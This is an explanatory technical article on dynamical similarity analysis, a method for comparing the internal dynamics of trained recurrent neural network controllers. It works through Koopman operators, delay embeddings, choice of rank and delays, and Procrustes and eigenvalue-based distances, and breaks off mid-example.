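# Dynamical similarity analysis of trained neural network controllers

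## Controllers, hidden states and why their dynamics are compared

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) measures how similarly two systems change over time. It fits a linear model to recordings of each system's activity, rotates or reflects one model to match the other as closely as possible, and computes the distance that remains between them. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Beyond Geometry* to tell whether two neural networks that carry out the same computation do so by the same internal process.

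Engineers can train a neural network controller to steer a robot or navigate a maze. A second training run that differs only in its random initialization will often produce a network that performs about as well, though the individual weights of the two networks may have little in common. It is harder to tell whether the networks work the same way internally, and test scores are not enough to determine this.

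### Recurrent controllers

A controller, or policy, is a network that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. A recurrent controller also has a memory: a hidden state, which is the vector of its internal activity at one time step. In the notation of Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, two rules describe it:

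h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = π(o(t), h(t))

Here h is the hidden state, o the observation and a the action. Some controllers sample the action from a distribution given by π. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as the information needed, along with the present input, to determine what the system will do next without using its full history. A feedforward network has no such state, so it cannot determine from a single snapshot of a balancing pole which way the pole is falling. A recurrent controller can, because its hidden state retains information about the previous snapshot.

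The architecture is the form of f. In a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network, f multiplies the hidden state and the observation by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a fixed activation function to each entry. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) add gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. Mamba, a newer design, uses an update that is linear in the state, with coefficients that depend on the input. The seed is the random number that determines a network's starting weights and training noise. Networks that differ only in seed have the same form of f but end training with different weights.

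Two networks that compute exactly the same function can still look different when compared unit by unit. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* that reordering the hidden units within a layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. Unit 12 of one network therefore has no natural counterpart in another, so a comparison has to use the pattern of activity as a whole.

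A controller's actions affect its later observations, forming a closed loop that complicates any comparison between controllers. Suppose two controllers drive the same car from the same spot and one brakes slightly earlier. From then on they receive different views of the road, so their hidden states diverge even if f is identical in both. Li and colleagues handle this by combining the environment's state s(t) and the hidden state h(t) into one state, (s(t), h(t)), with one rule that advances both. This joint system can be studied like any other dynamical system, but its patterns arise from the network and environment together, so attributing a pattern to the network takes further work.

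### Fixed points, line attractors and limit cycles

A network's dynamics are the rule that maps each hidden state to the next. These rules can rarely be solved analytically, so researchers describe them by where the state ends up.

A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. When the observation is held constant at o\*, a fixed point h\* satisfies h\* = f(h\*, o\*). If the fixed point is stable, nearby states converge to it. Similarly, when a gust slows a car using cruise control on a level road, the throttle opens and the speed settles back to the set value.

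A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. The state returns to the line after a push across it but stays at its new position after a push along it, so it can store a quantity. A television's volume setting behaves this way, changing with each button press and staying constant between presses.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, meaning that no other closed orbits lie right beside it. Steady walking is an example, and someone who stumbles returns to the same stride within a few steps. A frictionless pendulum has no limit cycles because a small push moves it to a neighboring closed orbit, where it stays. Li and colleagues report limit cycles in the joint state of network and environment for controllers that solve mazes and simple video games.

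Close to a fixed point h\*, even a complicated rule is nearly linear, so a small displacement d from h\* evolves as d(t+1) ≈ J d(t), where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the hidden state. Along an eigenvector of J, the displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude and grows if it is larger. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 leaves the displacement unchanged, which is characteristic of a line attractor. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the displacement spiral, and their angle gives the rotation per step.

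### Geometry and dynamics

The geometry of a network's activity is the shape that its hidden states trace out. It leaves out the dynamics, the rule that moves the network from one state to the next. Two networks can have similar geometry but different dynamics, or the reverse.

The first example is a pair of one-unit networks with the same geometry. Both start at 0 and pass through 1, 2 and 3, so their recordings are identical. Network A adds its input to its current state, and its input is 1 at every step. Network B halves its state before adding its input, and its inputs are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the inputs are then switched off, network A stays at 3 because it has a line attractor, which lets it hold a value without input. Network B falls to 1.5, then 0.75, and continues towards its single fixed point at 0.

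In the opposite case, two networks follow the same rule but their states trace different shapes. For example, one network's state might move 10 degrees around a circle at each step, while a second network goes through the same motion with its activity unevenly stretched, so that the circle becomes a lopsided oval. Both states return to their starting points after 36 steps, having visited corresponding points in the same order. Ostrow and colleagues describe the first case as a false positive and this one as a false negative for methods that compare only shape.

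Most standard tools for comparing networks are of that kind. Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one network's states to bring them as close as possible to the other's and takes the remaining gap as the distance. Representational similarity analysis builds a table for each network of how differently it responds to every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables of pairwise similarities, giving most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the directions in which each network's activity barely varies, finds the linear combinations of the rest that correlate best across the two networks, and averages the correlations.

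All four pair each state of one network with the other network's state at the same time step, and none uses the order of the time steps. Shuffling the time steps of both recordings in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

### When two rules count as the same

Two networks describe their states in different coordinates, so their rules will almost never be equal as written. Dynamical systems theory has a standard notion of sameness for this situation, topological conjugacy. Let f advance the first system and g the second, where f now stands for the update with the observation held constant, or for the joint rule of network and environment. Let φ be a relabelling that assigns to each state x of the first system a state φ(x) of the second. The relabelling must be continuous and reversible, with a continuous inverse. The systems are topologically conjugate if some such φ satisfies

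φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every x.

In words, taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Here is an example on the real line:

f(x) = x/2, g(y) = y/8, φ(x) = x³

φ(f(x)) = (x/2)³ = x³/8 = g(φ(x))

The first system halves its state at each step and the second divides it by eight, and cubing turns every trajectory of the first into a trajectory of the second. Both have a single stable fixed point at 0. Conjugacy preserves properties such as the number of fixed points, their stability and the number of steps in a cycle. It doesn't preserve distances or the speed of approach to a fixed point, which here differs by a factor of four per step.

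Linear systems can be held to a stricter standard. If f and g are matrices A and B, the relabelling can be required to be a matrix H too, with A = H⁻¹BH. Redman and colleagues use this case to introduce conjugacy, and they give matching eigenvalues as the test. (Matrices with repeated eigenvalues can have the same eigenvalues even when no such H exists.) The test covers only linear relabellings. The halving system and its partner are conjugate, but they fail the test because their eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/8. "The same dynamics" can therefore mean at least two things, and a method that compares eigenvalues will treat some conjugate systems as different.

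### The Koopman operator

Testing for conjugacy directly is rarely practical, because φ could be any continuous reversible function and there is no finite list to search. The Koopman operator offers a way round. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, trace the idea to Bernard Koopman in the 1930s. He proposed to follow measurements of the state in place of the state itself. For a system x → F(x) and a measurement m, which is any function that turns a state into a number, the Koopman operator K produces a new measurement:

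(Km)(x) = m(F(x))

That is, Km read off now equals m read off one step later. The operator is linear whatever F is, since advancing a weighted sum of two measurements gives the same weighted sum of the advanced measurements:

K(αm + βn) = (αm + βn)∘F = α(m∘F) + β(n∘F) = αKm + βKn

Tracking an extra quantity can make a nonlinear system linear. For example, suppose that at each step x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ and x₂ becomes 0.8x₂ + x₁². The x₁² term makes this rule nonlinear. If we also track z = x₁², then z becomes 0.25z and x₂ becomes 0.8x₂ + z, so a 3 × 3 matrix gives an exact linear rule for all three quantities.

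For most systems, no finite list of measurements is enough. For the map x → 3x(1 − x), the next value of x depends on x², the next value of x² depends on x³ and x⁴, and the list of powers never ends. The full operator acts on infinitely many measurements, so in practice one fits a finite matrix that approximates it.

Conjugacy carries over to this setting, as Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) derive in *Beyond DSA*. Applying the relabelling φ before any measurement v on the second system gives v(φ(x)), a measurement on the first. Because φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)), it follows that v(φ(f(x))) = v(g(φ(x))). Translating v and then advancing it with the first system's operator therefore gives the same result as advancing v with the second system's operator and then translating it. This translation of measurements is linear even when φ is nonlinear. A search for a nonlinear match between two nonlinear rules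 thus becomes a search for a linear match between two linear operators, which is why DSA fits linear models to nonlinear networks. However, Godara and colleagues dispute that the matches DSA allows are the right ones for detecting conjugacy.

### The 2019 result

Well before DSA existed, a large experiment showed that comparing trained networks by their geometry and by their dynamics leads to different conclusions. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four architectures (vanilla, GRU, LSTM and a simpler gated design, the UGRNN), each with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They trained each of these 96 configurations with 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

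In the first of three tasks, a network receives three streams of occasional pulses, each +1 or −1, and must report the last pulse on each stream. In the second, it receives a constant number and must produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on that number. In the third, it receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must add up the cued signal over time while ignoring the other.

They compared the geometry of the networks' activity with SVCCA and checked the pattern with CKA. In all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. A GRU's activity resembled that of other GRUs more than that of an LSTM trained on the same task.

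To study the dynamics, the team searched each network numerically for fixed points while holding the inputs constant. On the memory task, the representative network they describe had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube, one for each combination of three remembered bits. Unstable fixed points between the corners directed the state to the correct corner when a pulse arrived. To compare networks, the team started each one 100 times from just beside every fixed point, recorded where the state went, and built a graph of transition probabilities. The graphs were very similar across architectures. On the sine task, each frequency had one fixed point in the middle of the orbit, with a pair of eigenvalues whose angle roughly matched the required frequency. This arrangement did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function. On the third task, every architecture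 formed an approximate line attractor.

The agreement has limits, since on the third task the fixed-point structure still clustered by activation function. Both kinds of network used broadly the same strategy, but the vanilla networks held the running sum in a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. Comparing the graphs also required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so the team discarded the networks that did not. These were less than 10% of the population, but their structure differed most plainly from the rest.

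The experiment also gave a reason not to rely on geometric scores alone. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the inputs of the third task through untrained vanilla networks. On average, the trained networks that used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, were closer to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The score reflected the choice of activation function more than whether a network could do the task.

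None of these networks was a controller in the sense used here, because the experimenters set the inputs and a network's outputs did not affect its later inputs. The fixed-point method also requires a constant input, which a controller never has while it is acting. This work therefore left open whether the shared structure persists in the closed loop, and how to measure it without finding and counting fixed points.

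### Geometry, dynamics and behaviour

Researchers can compare the geometry, dynamics or behaviour of two controllers. To compare geometry, they compare the shapes of the recorded hidden states, using Procrustes analysis or a related method. To compare dynamics, they compare the rules that move those states, using either their fixed points and cycles or fitted linear models, as in DSA. To compare behaviour, they check only whether the controllers take the same actions when they receive the same observations.

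Networks that are similar in behaviour, geometry or dynamics need not be similar in the other two. All the networks in the 2019 experiment reached low error on their tasks, but their geometry varied with the architecture. Dynamics do not determine behaviour either, because the action rule π is applied to the hidden state that the update f produces. Two controllers can run through the same internal cycle but have different action rules, so one might turn left at the point where the other turns right.

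## Recording the activity of trained networks and fitting a linear model

DSA turns the recordings of each network into a single matrix, the fitted operator, and computes its distance from these matrices alone. Anything that the recordings leave out, or that the fit fails to capture, is therefore missing from the comparison. Ostrow and colleagues took these steps for the three-stream memory task (the "flip-flop" task) from the 2019 experiment:

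1. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units with four architectures, two activation functions, two learning rates and several seeds per combination. They kept only networks whose mean squared error was below 0.05, which left 240.
2. They ran every network on the same 64 input sequences and recorded its hidden state at each time step.
3. They reduced the 50 numbers per time step to 10 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activity varies most.
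4. They stacked the 10 numbers from each moment with those from earlier steps. With 75 steps in a stack, this gave 750 numbers per moment.
5. They applied a singular value decomposition to the stacked numbers and kept the 100 strongest patterns.
6. They used linear regression to find the 100 × 100 matrix that best predicts the next values of these patterns from the present ones.

The same steps apply to controllers, but several of them involve choices that can change the result.

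### Seeds and the performance criterion

Two networks that differ only in seed will usually be some distance apart, and other distances have to be judged against that one. If a researcher trains one GRU and one LSTM, any distance between them could come from the architecture or just from the seeds. The flip-flop set had an average of 15 networks for each combination of settings. In *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) trained 72 recurrent networks for each training condition.

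A performance criterion, such as a minimum average reward or share of episodes solved for a controller, removes networks that never learned the task. Requiring equal performance is trickier because it can pair fully trained networks with ones saved so early in training that their dynamics have barely developed. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Pixels over Symbols*, where they trained networks to judge whether pictures in a sequence match. Some networks received the pictures and others received symbolic codes for what the pictures show. The symbolic networks became much more accurate, so to compare behaviour the team used copies of them saved early in training, at about 80% accuracy. Most had reached that level within the first epoch. Under DSA, the dynamics of these early copies were close to those of networks with random recurrent weights, so the team used the fully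 trained networks to compare dynamics.

### What to record

The recording should include everything the network carries from one step to the next. For an LSTM, this means the hidden state and the cell state, since its next step depends on both.

The time steps must be equal, because the fitted operator describes the change over one step. Suppose two controllers produce the same oscillation, but one updates 20 times a second and the other 10. If the oscillation advances 30 degrees per step in the faster controller, it advances 60 degrees per step in the slower one, so their operators will differ. Keeping every second sample from the faster controller makes the time steps equal.

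**Identical inputs or free rollouts.** It is easy to give every network the same inputs when the experimenter controls them. In a closed loop, researchers can either let each controller drive freely or record the observations from one run and replay them to every controller, ignoring the actions that the controllers choose. With replay, any differences in hidden state come from the networks. However, a controller that would have braked receives images of a car that keeps going, and its hidden state may enter regions that it never reaches when the controller is driving.

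The alternative is to let each controller act freely, which records the states that occur in use but mixes differences between the networks with differences in the inputs they received. Saving the inputs alongside the hidden states helps because some extensions of DSA include the inputs in the fit. For the reinforcement-learning networks in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), the input at each step combined the current observation with the previous action and the previous reward.

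**Single trials or averages.** Neuroscientists often average many repetitions of a trial to remove noise. The noise is useful for DSA because it shows how the network responds to small random pushes. Ostrow and colleagues demonstrated this with three noisy systems. One has two stable fixed points, one has a line attractor and one has a single stable fixed point. They chose the inputs to the last two so that their average trajectories matched the first system's at every step.

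Let x(t) be the state in a single trial, x̄(t) the average over trials and ȳ(t) the average trajectory to be matched. With a rule matrix A and a small step size α, and leaving out the noise term, the adjusted systems follow

x(t+1) = x(t) + αA(x(t) − x̄(t)) + ȳ(t+1) − x̄(t).

Averaging both sides over trials gives x̄(t+1) = ȳ(t+1), so the averages contain no trace of A. Subtracting this average from the single trial, and writing d(t) for x(t) − x̄(t), gives

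d(t+1) = (I + αA) d(t).

Averaging removes the deviations from the average, which are the only evidence that distinguishes the two systems. These deviations follow each system's own dynamics. In the line attractor, the matrix A has eigenvalues −1 and 0, so a deviation along the line persists. In the system with one fixed point, the eigenvalues are −1 and −0.5, so every deviation decays.

Many trained controllers have no internal noise, so the variation has to come from elsewhere, such as different starting positions, randomly sampled actions or deliberate disturbances.

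A fitted operator can only describe the part of the state space that the runs visited. If a walking controller never stumbles, its hidden state may trace one closed loop repeatedly. Unless some runs include pushes, the recordings can't show whether that loop is a limit cycle. Ostrow and colleagues had a related problem with a network whose activity moves along a line of stable states. Under a constant input, the activity could get stuck at one end of the line, so they reversed the direction of the input at random times.

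### Why the fit needs past values

Suppose that a recording contains one number per time step, x(t), which oscillates steadily and advances 30 degrees per step:

x(t) = cos(30° × t)

The simplest linear model predicts the next value by multiplying the present value by a constant. Over whole cycles, the best constant is cos 30°, or 0.866. This model is badly wrong because it predicts that the signal shrinks by 13% per step and never changes sign. After a full cycle of 12 steps, the predicted value is 18% of the starting value, while the real oscillation has returned to its starting value.

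The model fails because one value does not determine the next. The oscillation passes through 0.5 twice per cycle, and the next value is 0 when it is falling and 0.866 when it is rising. The regression can only predict their average, 0.433, which is 0.866 times 0.5.

Adding the previous value removes the ambiguity, because it shows whether the signal is rising or falling. The identity cos(a + 30°) + cos(a − 30°) = 2 cos 30° cos a gives an exact rule:

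x(t+1) = 1.732 x(t) − x(t−1)

On the way down, the previous value was 0.866, so the rule gives 0.866 − 0.866 = 0. On the way up the previous value was 0, and the rule gives 0.866. As a matrix acting on the pair (x(t), x(t−1)), the rule is

[ 1.732  −1 ]

[ 1    0 ]

Its eigenvalues are 0.866 + 0.5i and 0.866 − 0.5i. Both have magnitude 1, so the oscillation neither grows nor decays. Their angles are plus and minus 30 degrees, which correspond to a rotation of 30 degrees per step.

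This stacking of present and past values is called a delay embedding. Ostrow and colleagues justify it with a theorem Floris Takens proved in 1981 about deterministic systems whose states lie on a smooth, bounded surface of m dimensions. For almost any smooth measurement of such a system, 2m + 1 successive values are enough to identify the state. The stacked values then follow a rule that is topologically conjugate to the original one, meaning that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates turns one rule into the other.

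The theorem assumes that no outside input affects the system. A controller's hidden state does not meet this condition on its own, but the network and a deterministic environment together do. A delay embedding of hidden states from free rollouts can therefore reconstruct the joint system, and a distance based on this embedding may reflect the network or the environment.

Past values also help when the recording already contains the full state, because they give a linear model more to work with. In the Koopman example, where x₁ halves at each step and x₂ becomes 0.8x₂ + x₁², finding a linear rule required knowing that the square mattered. The previous value of x₂ does the same job. At the previous step x₁² was equal to x₂(t) − 0.8x₂(t−1), and it shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, so

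x₂(t+1) = 0.8x₂(t) + 0.25[x₂(t) − 0.8x₂(t−1)] = 1.05x₂(t) − 0.2x₂(t−1).

This linear rule describes a nonlinear system exactly, and we can find it by regression without knowing about the square. Most systems need more delays, and for them the linear rule is never exact. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) lists having to tune the delay as one of the practical difficulties of DSA, since the fit captures nonlinear dynamics only if the delays go back far enough in time.

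### From stacked values to a fitted operator

Let p be the number of time steps in a stack and τ the interval between them. Each row of the stacked data, called a Hankel matrix, is then

[x(t), x(t−τ), x(t−2τ), …, x(t−(p−1)τ)],

where x(t) can itself be a list of numbers, such as 10 principal components. Ostrow and Murphy, in *Tutorial 5*, a notebook for a Neuromatch Academy course, provide code that counts the present value as one of the delays. A setting of 1 in this code therefore means no past values at all. The code stacks each run separately, so no row joins the end of one run to the start of another.

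A singular value decomposition then splits the stacked data into patterns. Each pattern has a fixed profile across the stacked numbers, a strength (its singular value) and a time course that shows how much of the pattern is present at each moment. The rank, r, is the number of patterns kept, starting with the strongest. If v(t) is the list of the r time courses at time t, the fitted operator is the r × r matrix A that minimises the total squared error

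Σ ‖v(t+1) − A v(t)‖².

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which Peter Schmid introduced in 2010, fits a matrix that advances measurements by one step. In 2017, Steven Brunton and colleagues combined DMD with delay embedding and the singular value decomposition. They called this version Hankel Alternative View of Koopman (HAVOK), and DSA uses it. The eigenvalues of the fitted matrix A have the same meaning as those of the Jacobian, but A summarises the whole region that the runs visited, not just the neighbourhood of one fixed point.

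The decomposition rescales every time course to the same norm, so a weak pattern counts as much in the regression as a strong one. If the rank is high enough to include a pattern that is mostly noise, that pattern affects the operator as much as any other.

Ostrow and colleagues checked whether DSA needs both the delay embedding and the linear fit. They used a GRU and a vanilla recurrent network, each trained to produce sine waves of various frequencies, and measured the distance between them in four ways:

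- Procrustes analysis of the averaged hidden states.
- Procrustes analysis of the same averages after delay embedding.
- A linear fit to the hidden states without delays.
- A linear fit with delays, which is the full method.

These distances are all angles from 0 to π, where 0 means identical. The two networks were highly similar only under the full method. The team also compared the networks' power spectra, which show how much of the activity occurs at each frequency. The distance between the spectra was 1.41, close to a right angle (1.57), so the similarity was not visible from frequency content alone either.

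High similarity is probably correct, because the 2019 experiment found the same arrangement of fixed points across architectures on a sine-wave task. But the test used only one pair of networks, and a measure that rated every pair as similar would also have passed. The ablation shows that neither component was enough alone in this case, but it gives little evidence of how well the full method separates networks that differ.

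### What too few or too many delays and dimensions do

Fitting the 30-degree oscillation with one value gives a decay that does not exist. The same error occurs with two values and a rank of 1, because the strongest pattern, the sum x(t) + x(t−1), is itself a 30-degree oscillation, so its best constant is again 0.866. This pattern accounts for 93% of the variance in the stacked data, so a rule that kept just enough patterns to explain 90% of the variance would keep only this one and miss the oscillation.

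If we stack three values from a perfect recording, the first two determine the third, so the third singular value is 0. A little independent noise in each measurement adds a weak third pattern made up only of noise. At rank 3, a long noisy recording then gives the correct pair of eigenvalues plus a third near −0.69. This third eigenvalue describes a component that reverses sign at every step and soon disappears, which the oscillation does not have. More generally, according to *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025), too high a rank can add spurious components to the comparison, and too low a rank can lose essential information.

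Extra delays also reduce the amount of usable data. With p delays at an interval of τ, a run of T steps yields T − (p−1)τ rows, so a 100-step episode with 75 delays at an interval of 1 yields only 26 rows and 25 transitions. Episodes shorter than 75 steps yield none. Because episodes often end when the controller fails, long delays can remove the failed runs from the data and leave only the successful ones.

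### Choosing the settings by prediction

Researchers usually choose the number of delays and the rank by fitting the operator to some runs and measuring how well it predicts others, over a grid of values. Prediction error normally falls quickly and then levels off as these values increase, and the smallest values at which it has levelled off are a sensible choice. The test data should consist of whole runs, because neighbouring rows in a 75-step embedding share 74 of their 75 time steps, and a random split of rows would put nearly the same data in both the training and test sets.

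The code from Ostrow and Murphy makes predictions for the data used in the fit unless the researcher supplies separate test data. It also copies the opening steps of each test run, which it needs to fill the first stack, into the output, so a fair score excludes those steps.

A model can predict well one step ahead and still have the wrong dynamics, especially if the time steps are short. For an oscillation that advances 1 degree per step, the best linear model that uses only the current value multiplies it by 0.99985. This model explains 99.97% of the variance in the next value, but it doesn't oscillate. Starting from a peak of 1, it predicts 0.99 after 90 steps, when the true value is 0. Predicting many steps ahead reveals this error, and the tutorial's code can do this by feeding the model's predictions back into it for a chosen number of steps.

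The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is an alternative that charges a model for its complexity:

AIC = 2k + N ln(RSS/N)

Here k is the number of free parameters, N is the number of data points and RSS is the sum of squared errors. A lower AIC is better. For a rank-r approximation to a recording of T time steps and n units, Behrad and colleagues use k = r(T + n − r). With 1,000 time steps and 50 units, going from rank 10 to rank 11 adds 1,029 parameters, so the higher rank lowers the AIC only if it cuts the squared error by more than about 4%. The Bayesian information criterion replaces the factor 2 with ln N, which raises this threshold to about 20%.

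Choosing the rank that minimizes either criterion is unreliable. Behrad and colleagues tested both criteria on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables, after projecting it into 128 dimensions. The correct rank was 3. Both criteria bent sharply at 3 but kept falling as the rank increased further, so choosing the minimum would have given a rank that was far too high. The team proposes an automatic rule for choosing the rank as part of a faster version of DSA.

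Ostrow and colleagues tested a grid of delays and ranks on ten of the flip-flop networks, using 15 principal components and 128 trials of 500 steps. Predictions improved steadily as either setting increased and soon levelled off. Many combinations predicted about equally well, and they concluded that the specific choice is not important. They do not state whether the scores came from held-out trials. The test also measured only prediction, and two settings that predict equally well can still give different distances between networks.

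### Using the same settings for every network

All the networks in a comparison should be fitted with the same settings. The rank has to match because DSA aligns the operators and then compares them entry by entry, which requires matrices of equal size. Ostrow and colleagues mention that one could pad the smaller matrix with zeros, but the zeros would act as patterns that vanish after one step, so two networks with the same dynamics could appear different because one was fitted at rank 20 and the other at rank 40. The number of delays can differ in principle, but then the patterns cover different stretches of time, and a difference between the operators is hard to interpret.

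A shared rank is a compromise when some networks have more complicated dynamics than others. Behrad and colleagues estimate a rank for each of the two networks and use the larger for both. This avoids losing part of the more complicated network's dynamics, but may fit some noise in the simpler one.

Published settings vary widely. The table gives the number of values recorded per time step, the number of delays, and their product, which is the size of the stack.

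| Recorded system | Source | Values per step | Delays | Stack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory networks | Ostrow and colleagues | 10 principal components | 75 | 750 | 100 |
| Three noisy systems with matched averages | Ostrow and colleagues | 2 variables | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Ring of stable states, bent into other shapes | Ostrow and colleagues | 100–250 units | 10 | 1,000–2,500 | 1,000 |
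| Ring of stable states, cut into a line | Ostrow and colleagues | 200–300 units | 10 | 2,000–3,000 | 100 |
| Image classifiers, followed over training | Ostrow and colleagues | 21 summary statistics | 4 | 84 | 45 |
| Picture-matching networks | Bai and colleagues | 10 principal components | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays, spaced six steps apart. If the present value counts as one of the 33, each stack reaches 192 steps back. They used this setting for simulated Lorenz systems, recurrent networks and Mamba models. Because settings differ so much between papers, distances from different papers can't be compared directly.

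The numbers in the last row of the table are small because the trials were short. Each trial had six frames, so two delays left four transitions, and Bai and colleagues capped the rank at the number of transitions in a trial. They also checked whether their conclusions depended on the settings. One conclusion was about networks that kept recurrent weights trained on symbolic codes but received pictures as input. At the default settings, these networks were no further from the picture-trained networks than picture-trained networks with different seeds were from one another.

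This held in 8 of 11 configurations of the analysis. The three exceptions used two principal components, three delays or a rank of 2. Changing the random seed of the analysis or the settings of the alignment search moved the average distances by at most 0.012 and did not affect any conclusion.

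## Computing the distance between two fitted models

Fitting produces one r × r matrix for each network. The entries depend on the axes given by the singular value decomposition, so DSA has to align the two matrices before subtracting one from the other.

### Procrustes analysis over vector fields

Let x(t) be the fitted state of the first network and y(t) that of the second, with x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t+1) = B y(t). Suppose both networks run the same process in different axes, so that x = C y for some matrix C. Then

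x(t+1) = C y(t+1) = C B y(t) = C B C⁻¹ x(t),

which means that A = C B C⁻¹. With real networks no C achieves this exactly, so DSA takes the smallest gap that remains:

d(A, B) = min over orthogonal C of ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖_F

An orthogonal matrix represents a rotation or a reflection, so it preserves lengths and angles. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Ostrow and colleagues call this calculation Procrustes analysis over vector fields, because a linear rule gives every state an arrow pointing to the next state.

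Ordinary Procrustes analysis multiplies by C only once, which is enough to align a list of positions, but aligning a rule that maps each state to the next requires both C and C⁻¹. In C B C⁻¹, C⁻¹ translates a state into the second network's axes, B advances it by one step, and C translates the result back. Without C⁻¹, C would rotate B's outputs but not its inputs, which can make a stable system unstable.

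For example, let B send (y₁, y₂) to (2y₂, 0). Starting from (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0), then to (0, 0), and stays there. Let C swap the two axes. The product C B sends (y₁, y₂) to (0, 2y₂), so the state (0, 1) moves to (0, 2), then (0, 4), and grows without limit. The full product C B C⁻¹ sends (y₁, y₂) to (0, 2y₁). From (1, 0), the state moves to (0, 2) and then to (0, 0), which is the original trajectory with the axes swapped.

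Ostrow and colleagues first write the distance with any invertible C, then restrict C to orthogonal matrices to simplify the search. This restriction loses less generality than it seems to. If an invertible matrix turns one network's stacked data into the other's and stretches some directions, the singular value decomposition removes the stretching by rescaling every pattern to the same norm, leaving only a rotation or reflection. This argument requires recordings of corresponding trajectories and a fit that keeps every pattern. It does not cover nonlinear relabellings, which Godara and colleagues show can need non-orthogonal alignments.

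### Two damped rotations

Let A rotate the state by 30 degrees per step and B by 60 degrees, with both shrinking it to 0.9 of its length. Their rows are

A: (0.779, −0.450) and (0.450, 0.779)

B: (0.450, −0.779) and (0.779, 0.450)

If C is a rotation, it has no effect, because rotations in a plane can be applied in either order. All four entries then differ by 0.329, and the distance is √(4 × 0.329²) = 0.659. If C is a reflection, it reverses the direction of B, and the distance is 1.8, so the minimum is 0.659.

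The angular distance treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and takes the angle between the two lists after alignment:

θ(A, B) = arccos( ⟨A, C B C⁻¹⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖) )

Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. For the two damped rotations the angle is 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the same C minimises both distances. An orthogonal C leaves the norm of B unchanged, so

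‖A − C B C⁻¹‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, C B C⁻¹⟩,

and making the left side small is the same as making the inner product large. This is the law of cosines, and it converts one distance into the other for anyone who knows the two norms.

### The metric property

Clustering methods and two-dimensional maps of networks work best when the distance between networks is a metric. A metric is zero only for identical objects, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the distance has these properties using the fact that ‖C X C⁻¹‖ = ‖X‖ for every orthogonal C.

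The distance d satisfies the triangle inequality. If C₁ best aligns B with A, and C₂ best aligns D with B, then C₁C₂ is a possible alignment of D with A, and its error is at most d(A, B) + d(B, D). Since d(A, D) is the smallest error over all alignments, it can't exceed this bound.

Their statement that the distance is zero only when A = B is too strong. It is zero whenever A = C B C⁻¹ for some orthogonal C, so two different matrices can be at distance 0. The distance is therefore a pseudometric on matrices, and it becomes a metric if we treat all rotated and reflected copies of a matrix as one object. This is the intended behaviour. *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2024) starts from the requirement that such a measure return zero for equivalent systems.

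### Comparing eigenvalues only

Redman and colleagues avoid the alignment altogether by comparing eigenvalues, which do not depend on the axes. They use a Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. In the notation of Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, a closely related version is

d(λ, μ) = min over matchings σ of √( Σ |λᵢ − μ_σ(i)|² ),

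where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A, μᵢ are those of B, and σ pairs each eigenvalue of A with one of B. For the two damped rotations this also gives 0.659.

The eigenvalue form relies on a theorem that two systems that settle to a stable fixed point are conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues match. The relabelling must be smooth in both directions, which excludes the cubing that links the halving system to its partner. Redman and colleagues add that matching eigenvalues do not imply conjugacy for chaotic systems, where no finite set of eigenvalues describes the dynamics.

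One test of the method compared online mirror descent with online gradient descent, two optimisation algorithms whose dynamics are known to be conjugate. The test repeatedly shuffled eigenvalues between the two algorithms' sets and recalculated the distance between the sets, to check whether the real distance was unusually large. In 25% of the shuffles the distance was at least as large as the real one, so the sets were not significantly different. When either algorithm was compared with the bisection method, which is not conjugate to them, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one. The method gave the right answer in both cases, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

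The two forms disagree when the matrices have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. Consider

A: (x₁, x₂) → (0.9x₁, 0.5x₂)

B: (y₁, y₂) → (0.9y₁ + y₂, 0.5y₂)

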